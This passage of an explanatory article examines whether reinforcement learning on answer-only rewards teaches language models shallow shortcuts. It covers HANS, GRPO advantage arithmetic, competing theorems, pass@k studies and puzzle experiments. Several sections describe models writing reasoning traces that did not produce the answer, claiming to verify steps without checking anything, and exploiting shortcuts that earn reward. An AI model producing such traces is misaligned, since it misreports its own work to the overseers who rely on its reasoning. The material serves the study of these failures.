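# Shallow heuristics behind apparent reasoning in language models trained by reinforcement learning

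## Shortcuts, answer-based rewards and written reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. Since about 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train such models to write out a long solution before giving an answer. Researchers call this solution the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. During training, the model tries a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The traces read much like a person working through a problem. They contain equations, changes of approach, statements that a step is being checked, and occasionally the discovery of a mistake.

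The method works by ordinary measures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. In one example from the paper, the model interrupts its work on an equation with nested square roots with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and writes that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step. It then squares both sides of the equation, which it had already done before the interruption.

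Nobody can tell from those lines whether the model checked anything. It might have been looking for an error, or it might have learned that such text tends to come before right answers. People suspected systems of scoring well through shortcuts before reasoning models existed, and those earlier cases are easier to follow.

### The word-overlap rule

The classic example, from 2019, involves natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system can get this right without understanding grammar by answering yes whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. But given the same premise, it would also answer yes to "The actor was paid by the judge", which the premise doesn't imply.

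In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 examples that supported this rule and 261 that contradicted it in MNLI, a standard training set for the task. The 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them had a negation only in the premise, and a model could handle those with a second crude rule about negation. So they built HANS, a test set in which overlap gives the wrong answer for half the sentence pairs. BERT, a Google language model that was among the best at the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where every word overlapped but the answer was no, it scored 16%, where chance is 50%, and on pairs that only swapped subject and object, it scored 0%.

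Other work had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed its failure mostly to the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT's score on HANS rose to 100%. But when they left out the passive sentences whose answer was yes and kept those whose answer was no, BERT got every example of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned a new rule that passives never imply anything. The original result has held up. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scores 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the same overlap cases, though with large variation between runs.

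*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, which is a rule that fits the training data and works on new data from the same source, but fails when the data change in a way that should not matter. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, so shape, size and location all give the right answer. The network learned location, and when the experimenters moved the shapes, it could only guess. An ordinary test set, with the shapes in the same positions as in training, could not have exposed the shortcut.

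Word overlap is still a usable shortcut on some tests, though the best models now seem to rely on it much less. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on generated deduction problems in which a statement is true, false or uncertain given some premises. A rule using little besides word overlap and negation phrases scores 71.8%, against 33% for guessing. On the items that rule gets wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.2%, down from 88.8% overall, and DeepSeek R1 scored 66.2%, down from 80.9%. The human participants, of whom there were only 18, did slightly better on those items than overall. Some of the models' drop occurs because those items include fewer "uncertain" cases, on which every model is most accurate.

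### How an answer earns reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is the training method behind most open reasoning models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to an open training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1. Earlier practice used a second neural network, trained on human preferences, to score responses, and such networks have shortcuts of their own, including a taste for length and neat formatting, as Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, describe. RLVR puts an automatic check in that network's place. One round goes like this:

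1. The trainer picks a prompt, say a mathematics problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes a group of separate responses to it, each with a trace and a final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 per question.
3. A verifier examines each response. For mathematics it usually extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key; for code it runs the program against tests.
4. Each response receives a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
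5. An algorithm turns the rewards into a push up or down for each response, and the update changes the model's parameters accordingly.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common choice for the last step. It judges each response against the average of its own group. The push on response *i*, its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

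where *r* is the reward, *G* the size of the group, std the standard deviation, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If one of the four responses in a group has the right answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Ignoring ε, the right response gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Before rounding, these four values sum to zero.

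Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that solves a problem one time in four will get all four answers in a group right or all four wrong about 32% of the time (0.75⁴ + 0.25⁴). For groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, they put the rate at 44%. GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token of a response. In a group of four with one correct response, every token of that response gets +1.73, including the step that solved the problem, the detour before it, and any "let me double-check" that came after.

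Now suppose the three wrong responses reasoned soundly but made an arithmetic error in the last line, while the right one copied a number from the prompt that happened to be correct. GRPO will reinforce the copying. Over many problems, sound reasoning should be right more often than luck, which is presumably a large part of why the training works. But if a shortcut succeeds as often as sound reasoning on the training problems, the reward will not favor the reasoning. DeepSeek said that it rewarded correct final answers and placed no constraint on the reasoning process. Its only other reward was for format, which required the trace to be between designated tags but did not depend on the trace's content. Verifiers also pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones, which is a separate problem. Gupta and Joshi observe that accepting a right answer reached by flawed steps is itself a verifier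 error if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

A few rewards depend on more than the final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs, where there is often no final number to compare. They found that when a model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws, so they rewarded the self-assessment as well. The proof's score, between 0 and 1, counted for 0.76 of the reward. The self-assessment counted for the other 0.24, depending on how closely it matched the verifier's score and whether the flaws it named were real. A proof that scores 0 therefore earns nothing if the model presents it as perfect, but earns 0.24 if the model accurately lists its faults.

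The resulting model could pick out its better proofs. For each problem, the proof it rated highest out of 32 scored well above the average. These scores were not fully independent, because they came from the team's own verifier, from which the proof-writing model was developed. Human experts graded the competition proofs, however, and gave the model 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. The model produced those proofs through a heavy search that relied on its own verification at every round. The Putnam result is therefore good evidence that training can produce real checking, at least when checking is rewarded.

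### Three different claims

A proof-writer that approves its own bad proofs has a fault, but it need not have taken a shortcut, and its trace may have done honest work up to the moment of approval. Discussions of whether reasoning models "really reason" tend to run three claims together:

- (a) The answer comes from a rule that will not generalise.
- (b) The written trace is not what produced the answer.
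- (c) A passage that looks like a check does not check.

Any one of them can be true while the other two are false, as some invented cases show.

As an example of (a), imagine a model that has learned to add the numbers in any word problem containing "altogether". Given 17 red apples and 25 green ones, it writes that "altogether" means addition, adds to get 42, and checks the sum by subtracting 25 from 42. The answer did come from the written addition, and the subtraction would have caught a slip, but the rule fails on "There are 42 apples altogether and 17 are red; how many are green?" *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes when a hint or loophole is present and fails once the experimenter removes it. This test measures only (a), although the paper also describes such a model as exploiting the hint in place of faithful step-by-step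 reasoning, which sounds like claim (b).

An example of (b) is a model that is asked whether 3,471 is divisible by 3. It sums the digits internally, a method that works for every whole number, and settles on yes before writing anything. It then writes four lines of long division, none of which is a check. Replacing those lines with dots would not change the answer, so the trace is idle even though the model computed correctly. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer fixed before the trace begins. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried to produce this fault by training a model on prompts that stated the answer and asked for plausible reasoning to go with it.

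In practice (b) is often a matter of degree. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open-weight models internally settled on an answer with when the answer appeared in the text. The two times often differed, usually because the trace continued after the model had settled. The early part of such a trace can be necessary for reaching the answer while the later part is narration, so the trace can improve accuracy and still mislead a reader about when the answer was formed.

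For (c), a model might solve an equation line by line, each line using the one before, and correctly reach x = 4. It might then write "Let me verify by substituting. Yes, this works" without substituting anything, and it would have written the same after reaching x = 5. The method is general and the trace produced the answer, but the model checked nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) sets a sensible minimum for a real check: there must be an earlier result, and the step must aim to confirm or refute it and do something towards that, such as recomputing, plugging values back in or looking for a counterexample.

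A trace may meet that standard without the model acting on it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes cases in which a model wrote out self-verification steps, ignored them, and gave a wrong answer. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), a study that used Japanese riddles, also found models that reached the right solution midway through a trace but failed to endorse it, kept searching and answered wrongly. This failure of judgement is hard to reconcile with the view that traces are always written to justify a decision already made.

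### Positional, lexical and structural cues

A rule that will not generalise, as in claim (a), still has to depend on some feature of the input. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but does not make that answer right.

Positional cues depend on where something appears, such as the corners in the star-and-moon pictures or an option's place in a multiple-choice list. Lexical cues depend on which words occur. Geirhos and colleagues cite a case in which BERT beat chance at picking the correct line of argument by detecting the word "not". The overlap rule is also lexical because it ignores word order.

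Structural cues concern how the parts of a problem fit together. One, which HANS tests, is the assumption that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, which leads from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept". Logic puzzles made of facts and if-then rules supply others. Each puzzle forms a graph, with rules linking statements, and the task is to decide whether a given statement, the query, follows from the facts. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) separates superficial features of such puzzles, like token counts, from structural ones, like the shape of the graph, which a model has to compute. In the paper's randomly generated puzzles, the right answer had a correlation of 0.43 with the number of times the query appeared, 0.28 with the number of rules and 0.08 with how much the graph branched. Adding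 pairs of puzzles with nearly identical counts and opposite answers reduced these correlations to 0.08, 0.02 and −0.02, though Vompa and Tammet warn that a model might still find subtler patterns.

Structural cues are the hardest to rule out because the correct answer also depends on the graph. A model can solve the puzzle by following the links from the facts to the query, but a model that relies on heavily branched graphs tending to go with "yes" will give the same answer on most puzzles without solving them.

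### Which studies bear on which claim

Researchers can test for (a), the rule that will not generalise, by reordering the options in test questions or changing one condition, then checking whether accuracy drops. Controlled training, in which the experimenter knows the correct procedure or has planted the cue, also provides evidence about (a). Researchers can use theory to work out which behaviours an answer-only reward would tolerate or favour, but not which of them a particular model has.

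To test (b), the idle trace, researchers have to interfere with the trace, for instance by cutting it short and making the model answer at once, or look inside the model for an answer that is already settled. Another approach is to give the trace to a second model. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) does this, both with and without the question, and instructs the second model to follow the steps without outside knowledge and report the conclusion they lead to. If the second model reaches the answer, the trace was sufficient to reach it, but this does not show whether the first model used the trace.

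To detect (c), the empty check, researchers measure how often re-checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, and they look inside the model for a computation that compares the result with the problem. A low rate doesn't by itself show that the checks are empty, because a genuine check of a correct answer also changes nothing.

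## What theory and repeated sampling say about answer-only rewards

Researchers disagree about whether answer-only rewards move a model towards shortcuts or towards correct reasoning over thousands of updates. They have published a theorem for each view, and both theorems can hold because they start from different assumptions about the training problems and the model.

### The argument that shortcuts win

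Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the pessimistic argument in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*. They treat each problem as a mixture of two hidden components, C and S, plus noise. C is the logical structure needed to derive the answer, such as the operations in an arithmetic problem. S is a shortcut feature, such as a variable name or sentence length, that correlates with the answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

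Their main assumption is that, on the training data, the reward R is independent of C given S, written R ⊥ C | S. Once you know the shortcut feature, also knowing the logical structure doesn't help you predict whether an answer will earn reward. They also assume that S is much easier to learn than C, meaning that a model starting from random parameters needs far fewer examples to learn S to a given accuracy.

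To get from these assumptions to a prediction, they use the information bottleneck, a picture of learning as compression. Let X be the problem and Z the model's internal representation of it. The mutual information I(A;B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In this picture, training minimises

$$-I(Z;R) + \lambda\, I(X;Z)$$

The first term favours keeping whatever predicts reward, and the second, with weight λ, penalises everything kept. Nobody trains a language model on this formula. Chen and colleagues call it a conceptual surrogate, and justify it on the grounds that ordinary gradient training tends to find simple solutions. S already predicts the reward as well as anything can, while C carries a larger penalty and adds nothing, so the least penalised representation that predicts well contains only S. The theorem states this as I(Z;C|S) = 0, meaning the model retains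 nothing about the logic beyond what the shortcut reveals.

The result depends mostly on its assumptions. Anything computed from S alone carries no extra information about C, by definition, so the substantive claim is that training leads to such a representation. Chen and colleagues argue for this claim from relative difficulty and do not derive it from the updates of GRPO or any other algorithm.

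Their second result is a bound on how well a shortcut-reliant model can do on new data. Sort all possible problems by the reasoning they require, and let η be the share of that space on which the training shortcut still works. If the model's average loss on the remainder is at least δ, then

$$\text{loss on new data} \ge (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

Suppose the shortcut works for 70% of problem types and the model gets everything else wrong. Its error rate is then at least 30%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of training problems, so adding ten million more of the same sort would not help, but adding problems on which the shortcut fails would. The bound assumes the model already relies on the shortcut, so it gives no reason to expect that a model will.

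The independence assumption is demanding in arithmetic. The logical structure fixes the right answer, so if C adds nothing once S is known, S must also fix the right answer on every training problem. A shortcut that is right on 95% of problems does not meet this condition, because attending to the logic would earn more reward on the other 5%. The star-and-moon pictures meet it exactly, because location identified every shape. MNLI does not, since about 11% of the examples that bore on the overlap rule contradicted it. BERT learned the rule anyway, so coming close can be enough, at least in supervised training, and the theorem has an approximate version for such cases. One surface feature seems unlikely to predict the answers to thousands of varied competition problems, although many small shortcuts together might cover a fair number of them.

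Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 472 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, changing a rule in each, for example so that addition comes before multiplication. After training on outcomes alone, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the rewritten ones. After training with a process reward, which scores each step of the trace, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Two other models showed the same pattern. The outcome-trained models often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated using the old one.

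This is decent evidence that step-level rewards make models more flexible about rules, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The "shortcut" was the normal order of operations, which the models had learned in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), and the results include no scores from before the reward training. Outcome rewards might have strengthened the habit, left it unchanged or weakened it a little.

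### The argument that correct reasoning wins

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, start from the fact that RLVR is applied to a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and able to write some correct solutions, rather than to one with random parameters. A sound method may therefore be easy for the model to learn, which weakens Chen and colleagues' assumption about ease.

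Let α be the chance that a response gives the right answer if its trace is correct, and β the chance if its trace is incorrect. Wen and colleagues assume that α > β, which they call the Logic Prior. They also assume that the group of responses contains both right and wrong answers, and that it is large enough for its average to be stable.

The proof is short. If a share *p* of the traces are correct, the mean reward is μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. A correct trace earns α on average, so its expected advantage under GRPO is (α − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Substituting for μ gives

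$$E[A \mid \text{correct trace}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{incorrect trace}] = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

When α > β, the first is positive and the second negative. Updates therefore make correct traces more likely, and by the theorem *p* rises with every round. In a real network the last step is only approximately right, because all responses share the same parameters and changing the probability of one can change the probabilities of others.

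Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem covers optimisation on the training problems and guarantees nothing about new ones. They also accept that the Logic Prior can fail, because a pretrained model may have biases or false beliefs that happen to lead to right answers on some problems. Training would then reinforce those biases and beliefs.

The algebra also doesn't depend on the traces being correct. The same proof works for traces that copy a number from the prompt, so copying will spread whenever those traces get more reward than the others. The theorem shows that GRPO spreads whatever goes with reward, which supports correct reasoning only where correct reasoning gets the most reward.

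### A worked example

A hypothetical model uses a sound procedure in 90% of its samples and a shortcut in the other 10%. The procedure is long and the model often makes mistakes, so the procedure gives the right answer 60% of the time. The shortcut is right 80% of the time on the training problems.

The mean reward is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62. Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is √(0.62 × 0.38) ≈ 0.485. The expected advantage is (0.60 − 0.62)/0.485 ≈ −0.04 for a sample that uses the sound procedure and (0.80 − 0.62)/0.485 ≈ +0.37 for one that uses the shortcut. Training therefore makes the shortcut more common, even though only 10% of samples use it at first.

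If the sound procedure instead succeeds 95% of the time and everything else stays the same, the mean becomes 0.935 and the standard deviation about 0.247. The sound procedure gets (0.95 − 0.935)/0.247 ≈ +0.06 and the shortcut gets (0.80 − 0.935)/0.247 ≈ −0.55, so the shortcut dies out even though it still succeeds 80% of the time.

In the first case, if the shortcut took over, training reward would rise from 0.62 to 0.80, which would look like progress. But if the shortcut worked only 20% of the time on altered problems, accuracy on those problems would fall from 56% to 20%.

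It is tempting to say that the first case simply violates Wen and colleagues' assumption, since the shortcut beats the sound procedure. But their assumption is about correct traces, and a sound procedure with an arithmetic slip in it is not a correct trace. Sorting the same samples by what happened in each gives this:

| Sample | Share | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound procedure, no slip | 54% | 1 | +0.78 |
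| Sound procedure, with a slip | 36% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Shortcut, right answer | 8% | 1 | +0.78 |
| Shortcut, wrong answer | 2% | 0 | −1.28 |

Correct traces now succeed every time, so α = 1. Incorrect traces (slips and shortcuts together) succeed 8 times out of 46, so β ≈ 0.17. The Logic Prior holds by a wide margin, and GRPO pushes the correct traces up. It also pushes the shortcut up, by 0.37 on average, and pushes the slips down, which offsets both increases.

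So the outcome depends on whether the model can learn to avoid slips. If it can, the sound procedure's success rate rises above 80% and the first case becomes the second. If it can't, training can reduce the slips only by making the model use the procedure less.

The two theories also differ in their assumptions about which strategy earns more reward. Chen and colleagues assume that the shortcut earns as much as reasoning on the training data. GRPO would then favor neither, so they also assume that training prefers whatever is easier to learn. Wen and colleagues don't need that preference because they assume that correct reasoning earns more. When the sound procedure succeeds only 60% of the time, the shortcut earns more than the procedure does, so GRPO favors the shortcut even without a preference for what is easier to learn.

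A training run that Wen and colleagues monitored suggests that the truth is somewhere between the theories. They repeated the recipe behind DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The share of right answers that came with a correct trace rose from the start. After 400 steps the model got most of the training questions right nearly every time, but on a typical one of these questions, only about 70% of the right answers had a trace without identifiable errors. When every answer in a group is right, they all have zero advantage, so answer-based training could do little more to correct the flawed traces behind the other 30%.

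### Counting successes over many attempts

If RLVR taught a model to reason in new ways, the model should solve problems that the base model it was trained from could not solve at all. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 1% chance per try therefore has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 tries. Raising *k* from 1 to a large number shifts the measure from how reliably a model solves problems to whether it can solve them at all.

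Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each (*k* = 1), sometimes many more, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. With 32-billion-parameter models on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the reasoning traces that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

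A model given hundreds of tries at a question with a short answer can get it right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer to a given question at least once in 1,024 tries. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read traces by hand. On the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of the 25 questions it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME 2024 questions, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Luck can't account for most of those successes, though the AIME numbers are tiny.

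Wen and colleagues addressed the same problem with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning trace are correct. One of their examples is an AIME question about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B wrote that the rhombus must be a square, which is false, and then placed the intersection of the diagonals away from the origin. It still arrived at the right answer, 480, so Pass@k counts the sample as a success.

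They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B at up to 1,024 samples per question. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every *k* on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger for the 2025 questions, which the base model could not have memorised because they came out after its training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets by either measure, and the trained model showed no gain on Minerva.

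The result depends heavily on the judge. There were too many traces for people to read, so a small DeepSeek language model assessed each one three times, and Wen and colleagues inspected some of the disputed cases themselves. Three verdicts from the same model tend to share mistakes, so they protect against error less than verdicts from three independent judges would. The judge might also have penalised the base model's terser style. Still, the base model's errors in the published examples are real, and the gap persisted whether Wen and colleagues required one favourable verdict, a majority or all three.

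Programming is a cleaner test, because a program that passes every hidden test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones on code too. Wen and colleagues, however, tested a different pair of 7-billion-parameter models on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, and found that the trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 samples on most versions. Before reinforcement learning, that model had already learned to write long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1's. The training recipe probably matters more than either team's main conclusion suggests.

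### Does falling pass@k mean lost ability?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the shortcut theorem, question what a drop in pass@k can show in a later reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that pass@k falls at large *k* but attribute this to overtraining, by which they mean continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

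Their argument starts from the fact that trainers typically draw only eight or sixteen responses per problem. If one in eight is right, the model's success rate is roughly 1/8, and its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁵. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256, but they can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already favours, at the expense of solutions that other problems may require. The estimated success rate is uncertain, since a problem with a true rate of 0.5% will also sometimes show a success in eight tries, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Allowing for that uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion much. In their calculation, a small improvement on a problem with no successes in eight is worth about 32 times as much as the same improvement on a problem with one.

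Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two harder test sets barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues then followed individual problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but more went from solvable to unsolved, so the total number solved fell. Chance explains some of these changes, because a model with a true success rate of 0.3% on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time.

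When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder test sets, which is harder to explain away. Under standard GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, but they scored wrong answers −1 rather than 0, so the model could still learn to avoid the failures it had sampled. Training only on problems with more successes made pass@256 worse.

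The reply also turns this idea into a training method that puts most of its weight on unsolved problems. On AIME 2025, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The test has only 30 questions, so the base model solved 16, the new method 19 and GRPO 14. On the three larger test sets, the method beat the base model by at most 0.4 points. The experiments used one training set and 7-billion-parameter models. The reply makes a strong case that a falling total can hide real gains, but its evidence that those gains are large is much weaker.

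### New skills from simpler ones

Mathematics benchmarks are poorly suited to settling this, because nobody knows what the base model was already trained on. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing four small algebraic systems. In one, each element is a move along a line. The distance is written in base 7, with the letters a to g standing for the digits 0 to 6. To combine FWD(ad) with BACK(ef), the model has to decode +3 and −33, add them to get −30, and write the result as BACK(ec). The other systems use rotor settings, knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's Cube.

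They trained models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. They explain the expected result by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time and the steps are independent, it gets five in a row right with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. It would probably fail in all of 128 tries, and an observer would say it lacks the ability. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, or about one in six.

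The results fit this account. Of the multi-step problems that the base models had failed in all 128 tries, the trained models solved 22.6% at least once in eight tries, with an average success rate of about 60% on those problems. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also predicted its accuracy on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while Qwen models declined much less.

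Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The base model could already do each step some of the time, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe RLVR as an amplifier at the level of steps. But users care about whether a model can do five steps in a row, and the base model could not do that reliably enough to be useful.

For the question of shortcuts, the experiment's design matters more than the label. A shortcut that relied on the appearance of single-operation problems should have failed on chains of operations that the models had never trained on. For the problems that became solvable, the models evidently learned the operations well enough to reuse them. As in the worked example, answer-based training reduced slips, so a sound procedure earned more reward.

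### Making solutions more likely is not learning a shortcut

Even if Yue and colleagues interpret their result correctly, it isn't evidence that RLVR teaches shortcuts, although people sometimes cite it that way. Suppose a base model solves a kind of geometry problem by a valid derivation in 10% of its attempts and fails in the rest, and training raises the 10% to 70%. The model has learned no new method, and pass@k at large *k* will hardly change. But the derivation is still valid and will still work when someone changes the numbers or the names, so it isn't a shortcut, even though the base model could already produce it.

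Conversely, a model could pick up a shortcut during training that the base model never used, and pass@k will rise if the test problems share the same quirk. The curves alone therefore reveal little about shortcuts. The traces that Yue and colleagues checked by hand are more informative, and they provide some evidence against shortcuts. For most of the hard problems they examined, the base model already had at least one correct solution that training could make more common. But training can amplify a bad habit from pretraining just as well, and the worked example shows when it would.

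Some of the improvement after RLVR may come from learning where to put the answer, rather than from better reasoning or a shortcut. Graders of mathematics problems usually look for the final answer inside a box. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a match in any box the model had written, the base model's scores rose on every test set. They suggest that a short run of RLVR partly teaches the model to put its answer where the grader will find it.

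### Machine-checked proofs of open problems

The strongest evidence that these models can do more than use shortcuts comes from outside the benchmarks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independently written checkers had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. Days later OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in optimization in *The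 poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* These results rule out the view that such models can only recall stored answers or match surface patterns, because there was no proof to recall and Lean rejects text that merely resembles one. They leave open how the models work on ordinary questions, where a memorised answer or a convenient cue is often available and nothing rejects a bad step. A model that can produce a valid proof when nothing else is accepted may still pick option C on a multiple-choice test because of its position in the list.

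## Training on puzzles whose correct procedure is known

Some puzzles have a short textbook procedure and a single right answer that a program can compute, so researchers know what a model trained on them should have learned and can check its output against the procedure. This makes shortcuts easier to detect than in competition mathematics, where a problem can have many valid solutions and somebody has to judge each trace. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two such puzzles. Training on final answers alone improved whole solutions to one puzzle, but improved only the accuracy of the final number on the other.

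### The two puzzles

In activity scheduling, the model has to fit as many activities as possible into one room without overlaps. The procedure is to sort the activities by finish time, then go down the list and take each one that doesn't overlap the last one taken. On one of the paper's examples, which has five numbered activities, it goes like this:

| Activity | Start | End | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
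| 5 | 04:48 | 06:14 | Take it |
| 1 | 06:09 | 07:24 | Skip it, because it starts before 5 ends |
| 2 | 07:13 | 08:23 | Take it |
| 3 | 07:29 | 09:28 | Skip it, because it starts before 2 ends |
| 4 | 08:24 | 10:18 | Take it, because it starts a minute after 2 ends |

The schedule is 5, 2, 4 and the count is 3. Taking the earliest finisher each time always gives the largest possible schedule, because it leaves the most time for everything else.

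The other puzzle is the longest increasing subsequence, or LIS. Given a list such as 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the model has to pick out as many numbers as possible, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. For each number, the procedure computes the length of the longest increasing sequence that ends there. This is 1 if no earlier number is smaller, and otherwise one more than the largest length computed for a smaller earlier number. The first three numbers therefore get 1, 452 gets 2 (after 335) and 606 gets 3 (after 452). The solution is the third, fourth and fifth numbers, a sequence of length 3.

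A model can also get that 3 without following the procedure. The longest unbroken rising run in the list also has length 3. Of the 120 possible orders of five different numbers, 61 have an LIS of length 3, so a model that always answered 3 would be right about half the time. The final number is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the procedure, and the exact sequence of rows is much better evidence.

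### How the experiment worked

Alam and Rastogi generated 2,000 instances of each puzzle, with 5 to 16 rows, and kept only instances with a single best solution. The test instances (462 for scheduling and 428 for LIS) had different numbers of rows from the training ones. Half of the prompts included a hint describing the procedure, but the hint did not significantly affect accuracy.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using five rewards in separate runs:

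- **Answer-only:** 1 if the count or length is right.
- **Answer plus format (LIS only):** 0.9 for a right length, and 0.1 for writing a trace and the two required answer lines.
- **Exact sequence:** 1 if the listed rows match the solution exactly.
- **Prefix:** the share of the solution that the list matches from the start, minus 0.1 if the list has the wrong length. In the example above, the schedule "5, 2, 3" earns 2/3, and "5, 2" earns 2/3 − 0.1 ≈ 0.57.
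- **Sorting (scheduling only):** 1 if the model writes out the activities in the correct sorted order, whatever schedule follows.

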